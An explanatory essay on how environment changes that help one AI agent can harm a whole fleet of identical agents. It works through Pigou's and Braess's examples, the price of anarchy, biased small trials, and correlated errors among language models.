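# Fleets of identical AI agents: how changes that help one agent can harm them all

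## Why a change that helps one AI agent can fail for a thousand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. A fleet is a large number of agents running at the same time on the same, or nearly the same, model and instructions. GitHub's *Run multiple agents at once with /fleet in Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a command, /fleet, that splits a programmer's request into parts and hands them to several agents at once, all on one default model unless the user picks others. On a larger scale, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports running hundreds of agents together on a single software project (Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

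An environment change alters what agents can use or see without changing the model. It might be a new tool, a lower price, more feedback, extra capacity or a different timer. The natural way to test such a change is to give it to one agent, then roll it out to the rest if that agent does better. Ordinary changes can pass this test and still fail when all the agents have them.

Write access to a shared folder is useful to one agent, but several agents can overwrite each other's work. The agents that GitHub's command launches share a file system without locks, so when two write to the same file, the later version replaces the earlier one without an error. In Lin's first design, agents coordinated through one shared file, where each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but twenty agents spent most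 of their time waiting for it and got through about as much work as two or three.

Cheaper calls are another case. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes many assistants, each working for a different user, that share one rate-limited API, an interface that accepts only so many requests in a given time. If too many of them draw on it heavily, throttling slows everyone. A price cut gives each assistant a reason to call more often and leaves the limit where it was. (Raising the limit may not help for long either, if the new capacity attracts new use, which transport economists call induced demand.)

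Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a case where more feedback slowed a group of agents down. Sixteen agents, each with one job, chose between a server that could take six jobs per round and one that could take two. When the agents could see the previous round's request counts, all sixteen went to the larger server. The ten that it turned away then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

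A single agent scheduled to run at exactly nine o'clock does no harm. But according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, if every session kept exactly to its schedule, many would call the company's API at the same moment. The software therefore delays most recurring tasks by up to half the time between runs, with a maximum delay of 30 minutes.

### A worked example after Pigou

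The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic mechanism in 1920 using an example of two roads, and *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits him as probably the first to notice it in traffic. His example applies equally well to tools.

Suppose a thousand agents each have a job to run, and their only tool always takes 1 minute. The operator adds a second tool that slows down under load, taking x/1000 minutes when x agents use it. One agent testing the new tool alone waits a thousandth of a minute, so on that evidence the tool looks worth rolling out.

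Now all thousand agents have the new tool. It never takes longer than the old one, however many agents use it, so no agent has a reason to keep using the old one. They all switch, x reaches 1,000, and each agent waits 1 minute, which is no improvement over the old tool.

| Agents on the new tool | Wait on the new tool (minutes) | Wait on the old tool (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
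| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| 1,000 | 1 | – | 1 |

The bottom row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. (With whole agents, 999 on the new tool and one on the old is also an equilibrium, but the total wait differs by less than a minute.) The row with 500 agents is the joint optimum, the set of choices with the lowest total wait for all agents together. If x agents use the new tool, the total wait is x²/1000 + (1000 − x) minutes. The slope of that expression, 2x/1000 − 1, is zero at x = 500. Half the fleet then waits half a minute and the other half still waits one minute, so no agent is worse off than at the equilibrium. But agents choosing for themselves won't keep to this split, because any agent on the old tool could cut its wait from 1 minute to 0.501 by switching.

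What is best for one agent can differ from what is best for the fleet because of external cost, a cost that an agent's action imposes on others and that the agent does not count. An agent that joins x others on the new tool adds a thousandth of a minute to each of their waits, or x/1000 minutes in total. When the tool is nearly full, the newcomer adds almost a whole minute to the other agents' combined wait and saves itself almost no time.

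The price of anarchy measures the damage as the total cost at equilibrium divided by the total cost at the joint optimum. If there are several equilibria, the convention is to use the worst. Here the ratio is 1000/750, or 4/3. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999 and Papadimitriou named it in 2001. It also credits Roughgarden and Tardos (2002) with proving that 4/3 is the maximum for any network whose delays increase linearly with load.

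A computing service close to its limit may slow down much faster than linearly. If the new tool took (x/1000)⁴ minutes instead, all thousand agents would still move to it and wait a minute each. But the best division, with about 669 of them on the new tool, would average roughly 0.47 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be about 2.15.

The size of the fleet matters as much as the shape of the curve. If 100 agents have Pigou's original new tool, they all use it, each waits a tenth of a minute, and no other arrangement would do better. Up to 500 agents, the equilibrium and the joint optimum are the same. Above 500, the equilibrium is worse than the optimum, and at 1,000 the new tool brings no benefit. So a change that works very well for a small fleet can be worthless for a large one. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports a similar result from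 experiments in which small groups of agents competed for a limited resource. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to population, which an operator can calculate before deploying any agents.

Pigou's fleet at least ends up where it started. In Braess's paradox, a new route leaves every traveller worse off than before.

### What a test on one agent measures

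In Pigou's example, the one-agent test correctly measures that the new tool takes a thousandth of a minute when one agent uses it. But the operator wants to know what happens when every agent gets the tool, and the test can't show this because it holds the behaviour of the other 999 agents fixed.

Network engineers have worked this out in some detail because they routinely test new algorithms on a small share of traffic before using them on all of it. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the effect a test measures from the effect the operator needs to know. Let T(p) be the average result for units that have the change when a share p of all units has it, and C(p) the average result for the rest. A test measures T(p) − C(p), but the operator needs T(1) − C(0), the difference between everyone having the change and no one having it. The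 two are equal if a unit's result doesn't depend on whether others have the change, but on a congested resource it usually does.

In Pigou's example, when a share p of the fleet has access to the new tool, those agents wait p minutes and the rest wait 1 minute. In a trial on one agent in a thousand, that agent saves 0.999 minutes, and in a trial on 5% of the fleet, each agent with the tool saves 0.95 minutes. After full rollout, every agent waits 1 minute again, so none saves any time.

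A larger trial does not always show the benefit shrinking. In a laboratory test by Spang and colleagues, ten applications shared one link, and each used either one connection or two. The link divides its capacity equally among connections, so an application with two got twice the throughput of an application with one, however many of the ten had switched. Two connections would therefore have looked better in a trial of any size. But when all ten applications used two, throughput was the same as when all ten used one, and the share of data that had to be resent was 200% higher.

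A small trial can also make a good change look bad. During the pandemic, Netflix capped the bitrate of its video, and Spang and colleagues later compared two very similar congested links, one with 95% of its traffic capped and one with 5%. Within each link, capped traffic had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped traffic, which made the cap look like a mistake. But throughput was 12% higher on the mostly capped link than on the other. Capped and uncapped streams on a link share the same queue, so the cap eased congestion for both, and comparing them within a link could not reveal that benefit.

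These were network protocols, but at least one experiment shows the same reversal with AI agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads, where an even split gives a travel time of 60 minutes. Some agents received yesterday's travel times, while others received a tip naming the emptier road and a warning that many drivers might follow the tip. In groups of twenty, the average travel time was 71 minutes when no agents had the warning, 65 when five had it, and 95 when all twenty had it.

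About 70% of agents given plain numbers chose the previously emptier road, compared with about 4% of agents given the warning. If three in ten agents get the warning, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about half. Real groups were less balanced than this predicts, but the direction is right. An operator who tried the warning on a quarter of the fleet would have seen an improvement and might well have extended the warning to the whole fleet.

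A trial on a few agents can miss risks other than congestion. In the theoretical model of *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), agents that can collaborate pose a different kind of risk once their number passes a threshold, so a reassuring result from a small population does not carry over to a large one. The model does not establish whether any existing population is near that threshold. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures of interacting agents cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance should address the whole system.

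### Three things "identical" can mean

The thousand agents in Pigou's example could all be different programs, as long as each picks the faster tool. But the agents in a real fleet are usually alike, and people who call them identical may mean any of three things.

Calling agents identical may mean that they run the same model. Such agents have the same tendencies but can still act differently, because a model's choices are partly random. In one version of the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, each group consisted of copies of a single model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the larger server 58% of the time, and every one of its groups used both servers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger server 99% of the time, and in 11 of its 12 groups no agent chose the other. The more strongly a model preferred one server, the more its copies crowded onto it.

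Or they may mean that the agents have the same instructions and triggers, such as the same prompt, data and clock. Reid and colleagues call both a shared base model and a shared prompt "model monoculture", but experiments can vary them separately. Ezaki and colleagues gave each of nine copies of GPT-6.1 Sol a number, with no instructions for using it, when the servers could finish at most eight jobs. When all nine got the same number, groups finished 5.12 jobs on average. When each got a different number, they finished 7.25, although the overall share of requests to each server hardly changed. Different numbers didn't help copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, which crowded onto one server whatever the numbers were. Agents on different models will also collide if their timers all go off on the hour.

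The last possibility is that the agents have the same owner or objective. These often go together, but one company can run a fleet in which every agent serves a different customer. Ownership determines who can step in. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. An agent's objective determines whether it has any reason to consider the harm it does to others.

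A common goal does not guarantee a good result, though. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude, with one owner and one goal, to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini got them making progress again by changing their environment. He added a test that compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with an existing, reliable compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

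### Four views of the cause

One view is that the failure comes from self-interest, because each agent uses shared resources in the way that is best for itself and ignores the harm this does to others. If so, a fleet of entirely different agents would cause the same congestion.

Another possible explanation is that agents built on one model respond alike to the same information, so many of them make the same choice where varied agents would have chosen differently.

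People who study automated markets tend to cite synchronised automation, in which many agents act at the same moment because they share rules, thresholds and timers. One example is a flash crash, in which prices collapse and often recover within minutes.

The remaining view holds that identical agents should be easier to coordinate than different ones, and that what fleets lack is a common objective.

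## The view that self-interest on shared resources is the cause

In 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop proposed that when traffic settles into a steady pattern, every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. This is a Nash equilibrium for a crowd so large that no single traveller noticeably changes the travel times. The condition applies equally to commuters, packets of data or AI agents built on twenty different models, as long as each takes its quickest route.

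People who blame self-interest for the failures of fleets build on this idea. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, show exactly where the harm comes from. If x agents use a link and each pays ℓ(x), one more agent adds two amounts to the total cost. One is ℓ(x), which the newcomer pays itself. The other is x·ℓ′(x), the extra delay it causes for the agents already there, which is its external cost. Agents at equilibrium have minimised only what they pay themselves, while the joint optimum takes account of both amounts. If agents had to pay their external costs too, then under mild conditions on the cost curves their equilibrium would be the joint optimum. (This is the reasoning behind congestion tolls.)

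"Self-interest" is a slightly misleading name, because the agents need no selfish motives. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the same equilibrium arises when a network protocol sends each packet along whichever path is currently quickest. They also describe a mechanical version, in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. An AI agent that tries to finish its own task as quickly as possible is "selfish" in the relevant sense, even if one company owns the whole fleet and means well.

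### Braess's paradox with 18 agents

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published his paradox in 1968. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation of his paper. A version with 18 agents makes the arithmetic easier.

Each agent has to get a job from start to finish by an upper or a lower route, each with two links. On the upper route, the first link costs each agent 10 times the number of agents using it, and the second always costs 210. The lower route has the same links in reverse order. If nine agents take each route, each agent pays 9 × 10 + 210 = 300. An agent that switched would be the tenth on the other route and would pay 310, so the 9/9 split is an equilibrium.

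Now the operator adds a bridge from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one. Crossing it adds nothing to an agent's total, and an agent that crosses uses both congestible links and avoids both fixed ones. The first agent to cross is one of nine on the first link and one of ten on the last, so its total is 90 + 100 = 190 instead of 300.

The other agents can also lower their own costs by crossing, whatever the rest do. Even with all 18 agents on it, a congestible link has a cost of 180, compared with 210 for a fixed link. Once all 18 cross, each has a total cost of 180 + 180 = 360. An agent that went back to its old route would have a total cost of 180 + 210 = 390, so none goes back.

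| Agents on the bridge | Cost to each agent on the bridge | Cost to each other agent | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 297.8 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 297.8 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 300 |
| 10 | 280 | 350 | 311.1 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 360 |

At the joint optimum, two, three or four agents use the bridge and the average cost is about 297.8 per agent, so the bridge is slightly useful if few agents use it. The first agent to cross saves itself 110 and adds 10 to the cost of each of nine others, which lowers the fleet's total cost by 20. The eighteenth saves itself 30 but adds 170 to the others' combined cost. The price of anarchy is 360/297.8, or about 1.21.

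Here too, a trial on part of the fleet would be misleading. When ten agents cross, their average is 70 lower than that of the other agents, but the average for the whole fleet is already above the original 300.

The best use of the bridge depends on whether the goal is to minimize the total travel time or the longest one. When two agents use the bridge, the other sixteen each have a travel time of 310, which is longer than before the operator built it. Braess defined the optimum by the longest travel time, and by that standard the bridge is best left empty. He thought mathematics could not settle the choice between the two standards and left it to traffic planners. A company that pays for all 18 agents might be happy with a lower total, but 18 customers with one agent each might not be.

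The example is good evidence for the self-interest view, because the agents don't have to resemble one another, copy one another or even guess what the others will do. Eighteen companies could have built them separately. (Real agents may still fall short of this much rationality. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, cite work in which simple learning programs did significantly better on Braess's network than rational agents would.)

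### When a new link does harm

Whether the bridge helps or harms a fleet depends on the fleet's size. With ten agents, the bridge lowers each agent's cost from 260 to 200, and having all ten cross also minimizes their total cost. With 50 agents, each has a cost of 460 when they split equally, and an agent that crossed would have a cost of 510, so none cross and the bridge has no effect. The bridge does harm only in fleets of 15 to about 40 agents. The harm is greatest with 21 agents, when the average cost rises from about 315 to 420.

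Braess's original network behaves the same way. With a traffic flow of 6, the extra road raises every driver's travel time from 83 to 92. With a flow of 2 it shortens the journey, and with a flow of 20 nobody takes it. These calculations treat traffic as a smooth flow that adjusts instantly. But Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, found a similar pattern when they simulated individual vehicles on a small grid of streets with stop signs. As demand grew, traffic on an added path first increased and then decreased. The path increased the average travel time and added no usable capacity.

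The paradox also depends on the network's layout. Milchtaich proved that a network with one start and one finish can show the paradox only if it is not series-parallel, meaning that it can't be built just by joining links end to end and side by side. A bridge between two routes makes a network impossible to build this way. So if agents work through a series of stages and choose among parallel tools at each one, adding a tool at some stage can be useless, as it was in Pigou's example, but it can't make every agent worse off. Adding a shortcut from the middle of one workflow to the middle of another can make them all worse off.

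The paradox also depends on how delay rises with load. Roughgarden and Tardos show that if the delay on every link is proportional to its load, the equilibrium is already the joint optimum. Adding a link can't worsen the joint optimum, since agents could ignore it, so in such a network it can't worsen the equilibrium either. When delays are linear in load, the paradox can occur only if some links have a fixed delay and some congest.

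### How much harm it can do

Roughgarden and Tardos's proof of the 4/3 bound for linear delays uses the amount that one more user adds to a link's total delay. If a link has x users at equilibrium and each is delayed by ax + b, the total delay is ax² + bx, and one more user adds about 2ax + b. With half as many users on the link, one more would add about ax + b, which is the delay each user has at equilibrium.

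Removing half the agents from every route leaves a half-sized fleet at its joint optimum, because the full fleet was using the routes with the lowest delay, ax + b. The smaller fleet's total delay is at least a quarter of the original total, because there are half as many agents and each has at least half the delay. However the other agents are put back, they add at least the equilibrium delay per agent, so together they add at least half the original total. No arrangement of the full fleet can therefore have a total delay below three-quarters of the equilibrium total.

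In the example with 18 agents, the equilibrium total is 6,480, so by the proof no arrangement has a total below 4,860. The lowest possible total is 5,360. With 21 agents the bound is almost exact, since 420 is about 4/3 of 315.

The bound also limits Braess's paradox. Any routing that is possible after an operator closes some links was also possible before, so closing links can't bring the total below the joint optimum of the full network. With linear costs, closures can therefore reduce the total by at most a quarter. Carissimo and colleagues point out that Roughgarden and Tardos took the bound as good news, because it limits how much harm a lack of coordination can do. But the bound assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. With a small number of agents whose jobs can't be split between routes, the worst ratio for linear costs is 2.5.

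The 4/3 limit no longer holds when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. The survey *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) shows that if travel times on the congestible links in Braess's network rise abruptly enough, the bridge can nearly double everyone's travel time. The increase can be greater in larger networks. If all traffic has the same start and finish, removing k links can cut travel times by a factor of up to k + 1. With two groups of travellers making different journeys, adding a single link can raise both groups' travel times by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

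Roughgarden and Tardos proved a limit on the delay that self-interest can cause when delay rises continuously with load. At equilibrium, where no agent can reduce its own delay by switching resources, a fleet's total delay is at most that of a perfectly coordinated fleet twice the size. An uncoordinated fleet can still waste a great deal of time within this limit.

### Why the harmful link is hard to find

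An operator that knows its cost curves can test any single link by removing it from a model and recalculating the equilibrium, which standard methods do efficiently. But sometimes a combination of links causes the problem, and the number of combinations doubles with each added link, so a network with 246 links has about 10⁷⁴ combinations.

According to Roughgarden, even when delays grow linearly with traffic, no efficient algorithm for choosing closures can guarantee a delay less than 4/3 of what the best choice would achieve, unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is an open question, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Leaving the network alone already guarantees a delay of at most 4/3 of the best, so if they are right, no efficient algorithm can improve on that worst-case guarantee.

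The proof embeds Braess's network in a larger one. Closing links helps only if the larger network contains two paths that share no junction, and finding two such paths between given pairs of points is a problem with no known efficient solution. This difficulty rules out a guarantee for every network, but not useful results on ordinary ones. *Detecting Braess Routes* (2021), for example, gives up on finding the best answer in exchange for a method that is fast enough for real road networks and accounts for queues at intersections.

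### Telling travellers about more routes

Telling travellers about an existing road can slow them down, just as building a new one can. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models a road network where each group of travellers knows only some of the links and can use only routes made up of those links. The informational paradox occurs when one group learns of more links and its own travel time rises as a result. If the whole fleet shares one list of tools, telling the agents about an existing tool is mathematically the same as adding a new one. The model adds the case where agents know about different tools.

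In one example, travellers can take a direct road or a two-stage route with a choice of two links at each stage. In whole numbers, group one has 1,300 travellers who know one link for each stage, and group two has 400 who know the other link for each stage. Everyone knows the direct road. At equilibrium, 1,000 travellers from group one take the direct road, while the other 300 and all of group two take the two-stage route. Everyone's travel time is 2.5.

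Group one then learns about the first-stage link that group two has been using. It is faster than the one they knew, so 600 of them now use it to go by stages. This slows group two, so all 400 of its members move to the direct road, where 700 of group one still are. That road now carries 1,100 travellers instead of 1,000, and the travel time settles at 2.75 for everyone, including group one.

This network is series-parallel, so the ordinary Braess paradox can't occur on it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that only a narrower class of networks is immune to the informational version. This class consists of networks in which every route has at least one link that no other route uses, and networks made by joining such networks end to end. They expect few real networks to qualify. The worst-case price of anarchy is still no higher than before.

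Better information about traffic conditions does not remove the problem. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated drivers who chose routes from their own experience or from data like that of a navigation app, and the paradox could still occur in both cases. This supports the self-interest view, because drivers could harm each other whichever kind of information they used.

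### Evidence from city roads

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, looked for harmful links in the road networks of three cities. For Boston, they modelled the principal roads as 246 one-way links and simulated 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common. At that volume, travel times at equilibrium were about 30% higher than at the joint optimum, the largest gap at any volume. When they closed one link at a time, most closures made journeys longer, but six made them shorter. Using the same method, they found seven such links out of 217 in London and twelve out of 319 in New York, so about 3% of the links across the three cities were harmful.

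These results come from calculations on real road maps, and nobody tested them by closing the roads. Every vehicle in each calculation made the same journey, and Youn and colleagues say that other start and end points could change which links do harm, and how many. The calculations also assume that delays rise with the tenth power of traffic, whereas transport models more commonly use the fourth. This choice could matter a lot, because the highest possible price of anarchy is about 3.5 with tenth-power delays and 2.15 with fourth-power ones.

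People usually cite three road closures as evidence of Braess's paradox in real traffic. In Stuttgart, investment in the road network in 1969 did not improve traffic until the city closed a section of new road. In New York, closing 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 reduced congestion nearby. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore the stream beneath it. An online tutorial, *Braess's Paradox*, cites all three as showing that the paradox "is not theoretical".

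I don't think they can carry that much weight.

Braess's paradox concerns a fixed number of travellers who change routes, so a test would have to show that about as many people made the same journeys in less time. A simple comparison of traffic before and after a closure can't show this, because some people may have stopped driving. When a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the city's other bridges carried more cars, but the total number of crossings fell. Fewer trips would explain faster traffic in Seoul as well as the paradox does, and much else can change in a city during the years it takes to remove an expressway.

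The New York closure lasted one day, Earth Day 1990, which was a Sunday, and publicity beforehand had given drivers a reason to stay away. Stuttgart matches the theory most closely, since the city added a road and then closed part of it, but it is a single case without a comparison. Youn and colleagues call the earlier real-world evidence "sketchy".

### Is the paradox a rare curiosity?

A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still doubt that the paradox matters, because it needs a particular layout and moderate demand, and selfish routing adds very little delay on some realistic networks. *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short note by Braess, calls the effect counterintuitive rather than a real paradox.

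*When is selfish routing bad?* provides the best numbers for the sceptic. It calculates a price of anarchy of about 1.005 for a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, at typical traffic levels, so no set of road closures in that model could save more than about 0.5% of total travel time. It also cites a study of students' journeys in Singapore that put an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy there. Finally, it proves that when delays are polynomials, such as the fourth-power formula, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic.

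This is a strong case against expecting large effects everywhere on roads, but it is weaker for computing services. A polynomial delay rises smoothly however much traffic arrives, while the delay in a simple queue goes to infinity as the load approaches capacity. Roughgarden shows that the worst-case price of anarchy does too. If Pigou's new tool were such a queue, the old tool might always take as long as the new one does when every agent uses it. In that case, the price of anarchy would be about 2.1 with the fleet's demand at 90% of the queue's capacity, and 5.5 at 99%. Operators who pay for capacity have a reason to run close to the limit.

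The sceptic's argument also concerns only Braess's paradox, whereas the self-interest view requires only external costs. Pigou's example has no harmful link, but its agents still waste a quarter of their time. So even if few networks contain a harmful link, that is not a reason to reject the view. Nor does competition for resources among a fleet's agents show that the fleet has such a link.

How agents choose can still change the result. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, modelled a population in which some travellers take the best route and the rest follow the majority. In their example, the paradox occurred under a wider range of conditions than when everyone is rational. But if someone could steer the followers, a new link could improve matters.

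Some crowding among AI agents doesn't fit the self-interest view. When all sixteen agents in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues crowded onto the larger server, they were not at an equilibrium, because any agent that had gone to the empty smaller server instead would have been sure of finishing its job in that round. If the agents had pursued their own interests more effectively, at least some of them would have avoided the crowd.

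## The view that sameness is the cause

Sameness might explain the crowding in the server experiment that self-interest does not. On this view, the danger is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or algorithm and so tend to make the same mistakes and choices.

The worry is older than AI agents. Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, warned that deep learning could make the financial system more fragile. One of their reasons, quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023), was that few people can build such models and they tend to have similar backgrounds. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned with the people algorithms judge. If employers share datasets or models, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software may be rejected everywhere.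 Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider fleets inside a single organisation. They use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared model could be dangerous when something unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also do harm under normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than whatever it replaces.

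In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither knows the candidates' true value, so each relies on a ranking that may contain errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for a human evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model.) The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms use:

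| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Whatever the other firm does, a firm does better with the algorithm. So both adopt it, and each gets 123.6 instead of 124.1.

When both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list. If that list puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her. With separate evaluators, the firm that hires second has its own list, which gives her another chance. The firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators.

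Kleinberg and Raghavan describe this as a kind of Braess's paradox, with the algorithm in the role of the new road. They proved that under the Mallows model it can happen for any candidate values and any level of evaluator accuracy, but only if the algorithm's advantage is small. In the example above, if the algorithm's factor were below about 0.45, both firms would be better off sharing it than using their own evaluators.

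The losses in these examples are also small, about 0.5% for the firms above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that the price of anarchy in this kind of hiring is at most 2, for any number of firms. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper, and Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 one.) Their proof requires each ranking to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

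Sharing an algorithm also need not lose information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one shared algorithm could combine all the information used by the separate ones, and so perform as well as them or even better.

### The effective number of agents

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the two firms either form independent opinions or share one. A fleet can fall anywhere between full independence and complete agreement, depending on how correlated its agents' choices are.

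Suppose each of N agents makes a choice that can be written as a number, such as 1 for one server and 0 for another. Each choice has variance v, and any two choices have correlation r, so their covariance is rv. The variance of the average choice is

[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

The average of n independent choices has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

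This n, the effective number of agents, is the number of independent agents whose average choice would vary as much as the fleet's. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of AI agents.

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit (1/r) |
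|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents count as about two independent ones, and adding another thousand barely changes that number. This greatly affects congestion. If a thousand agents choose independently between two servers with equal probability, the number on each server typically differs from 500 by about 16. If their choices have a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is about 354.

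The effective number describes how much the agents' average choice varies, not which choice they favour, so agents that each pick the larger server 99% of the time could be statistically independent and still overload it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models made rough numerical estimates. After accounting for a model's usual error on a question, two of its answers to that question were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, though, on three of the four data sets, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 within one model and 0.6 between models. At those values, even a very large fleet would count as about 1.1 agents if they all ran the same model and 1.7 if they all ran different ones.

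*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number also doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose each of a thousand agents is right 60% of the time. Half the time they all give the same answer, and the other half they answer independently. The correlation is 0.5, so the effective number is about two. But when the agents answer independently, the majority is almost always right, so the fleet is right about 80% of the time overall. Two independent agents that break ties at random would be right only 60% of the time.

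### How alike language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An operator that buys models from several leading companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

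Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are tempting, but shared errors weaken a vote whatever their cause. The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

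The correlation between language models varies by study and by pair of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used models to judge other models' answers, reports an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had correlations of around 0.9 with one another, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12.

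Even an accurate average correlation between models can hide how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of one set of questions. A standard statistical model that used their average correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of the actual rate.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, because multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety. They scored how similar the responses were on a scale where unrelated responses get 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

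In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both responses answered the same request. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When the researchers asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

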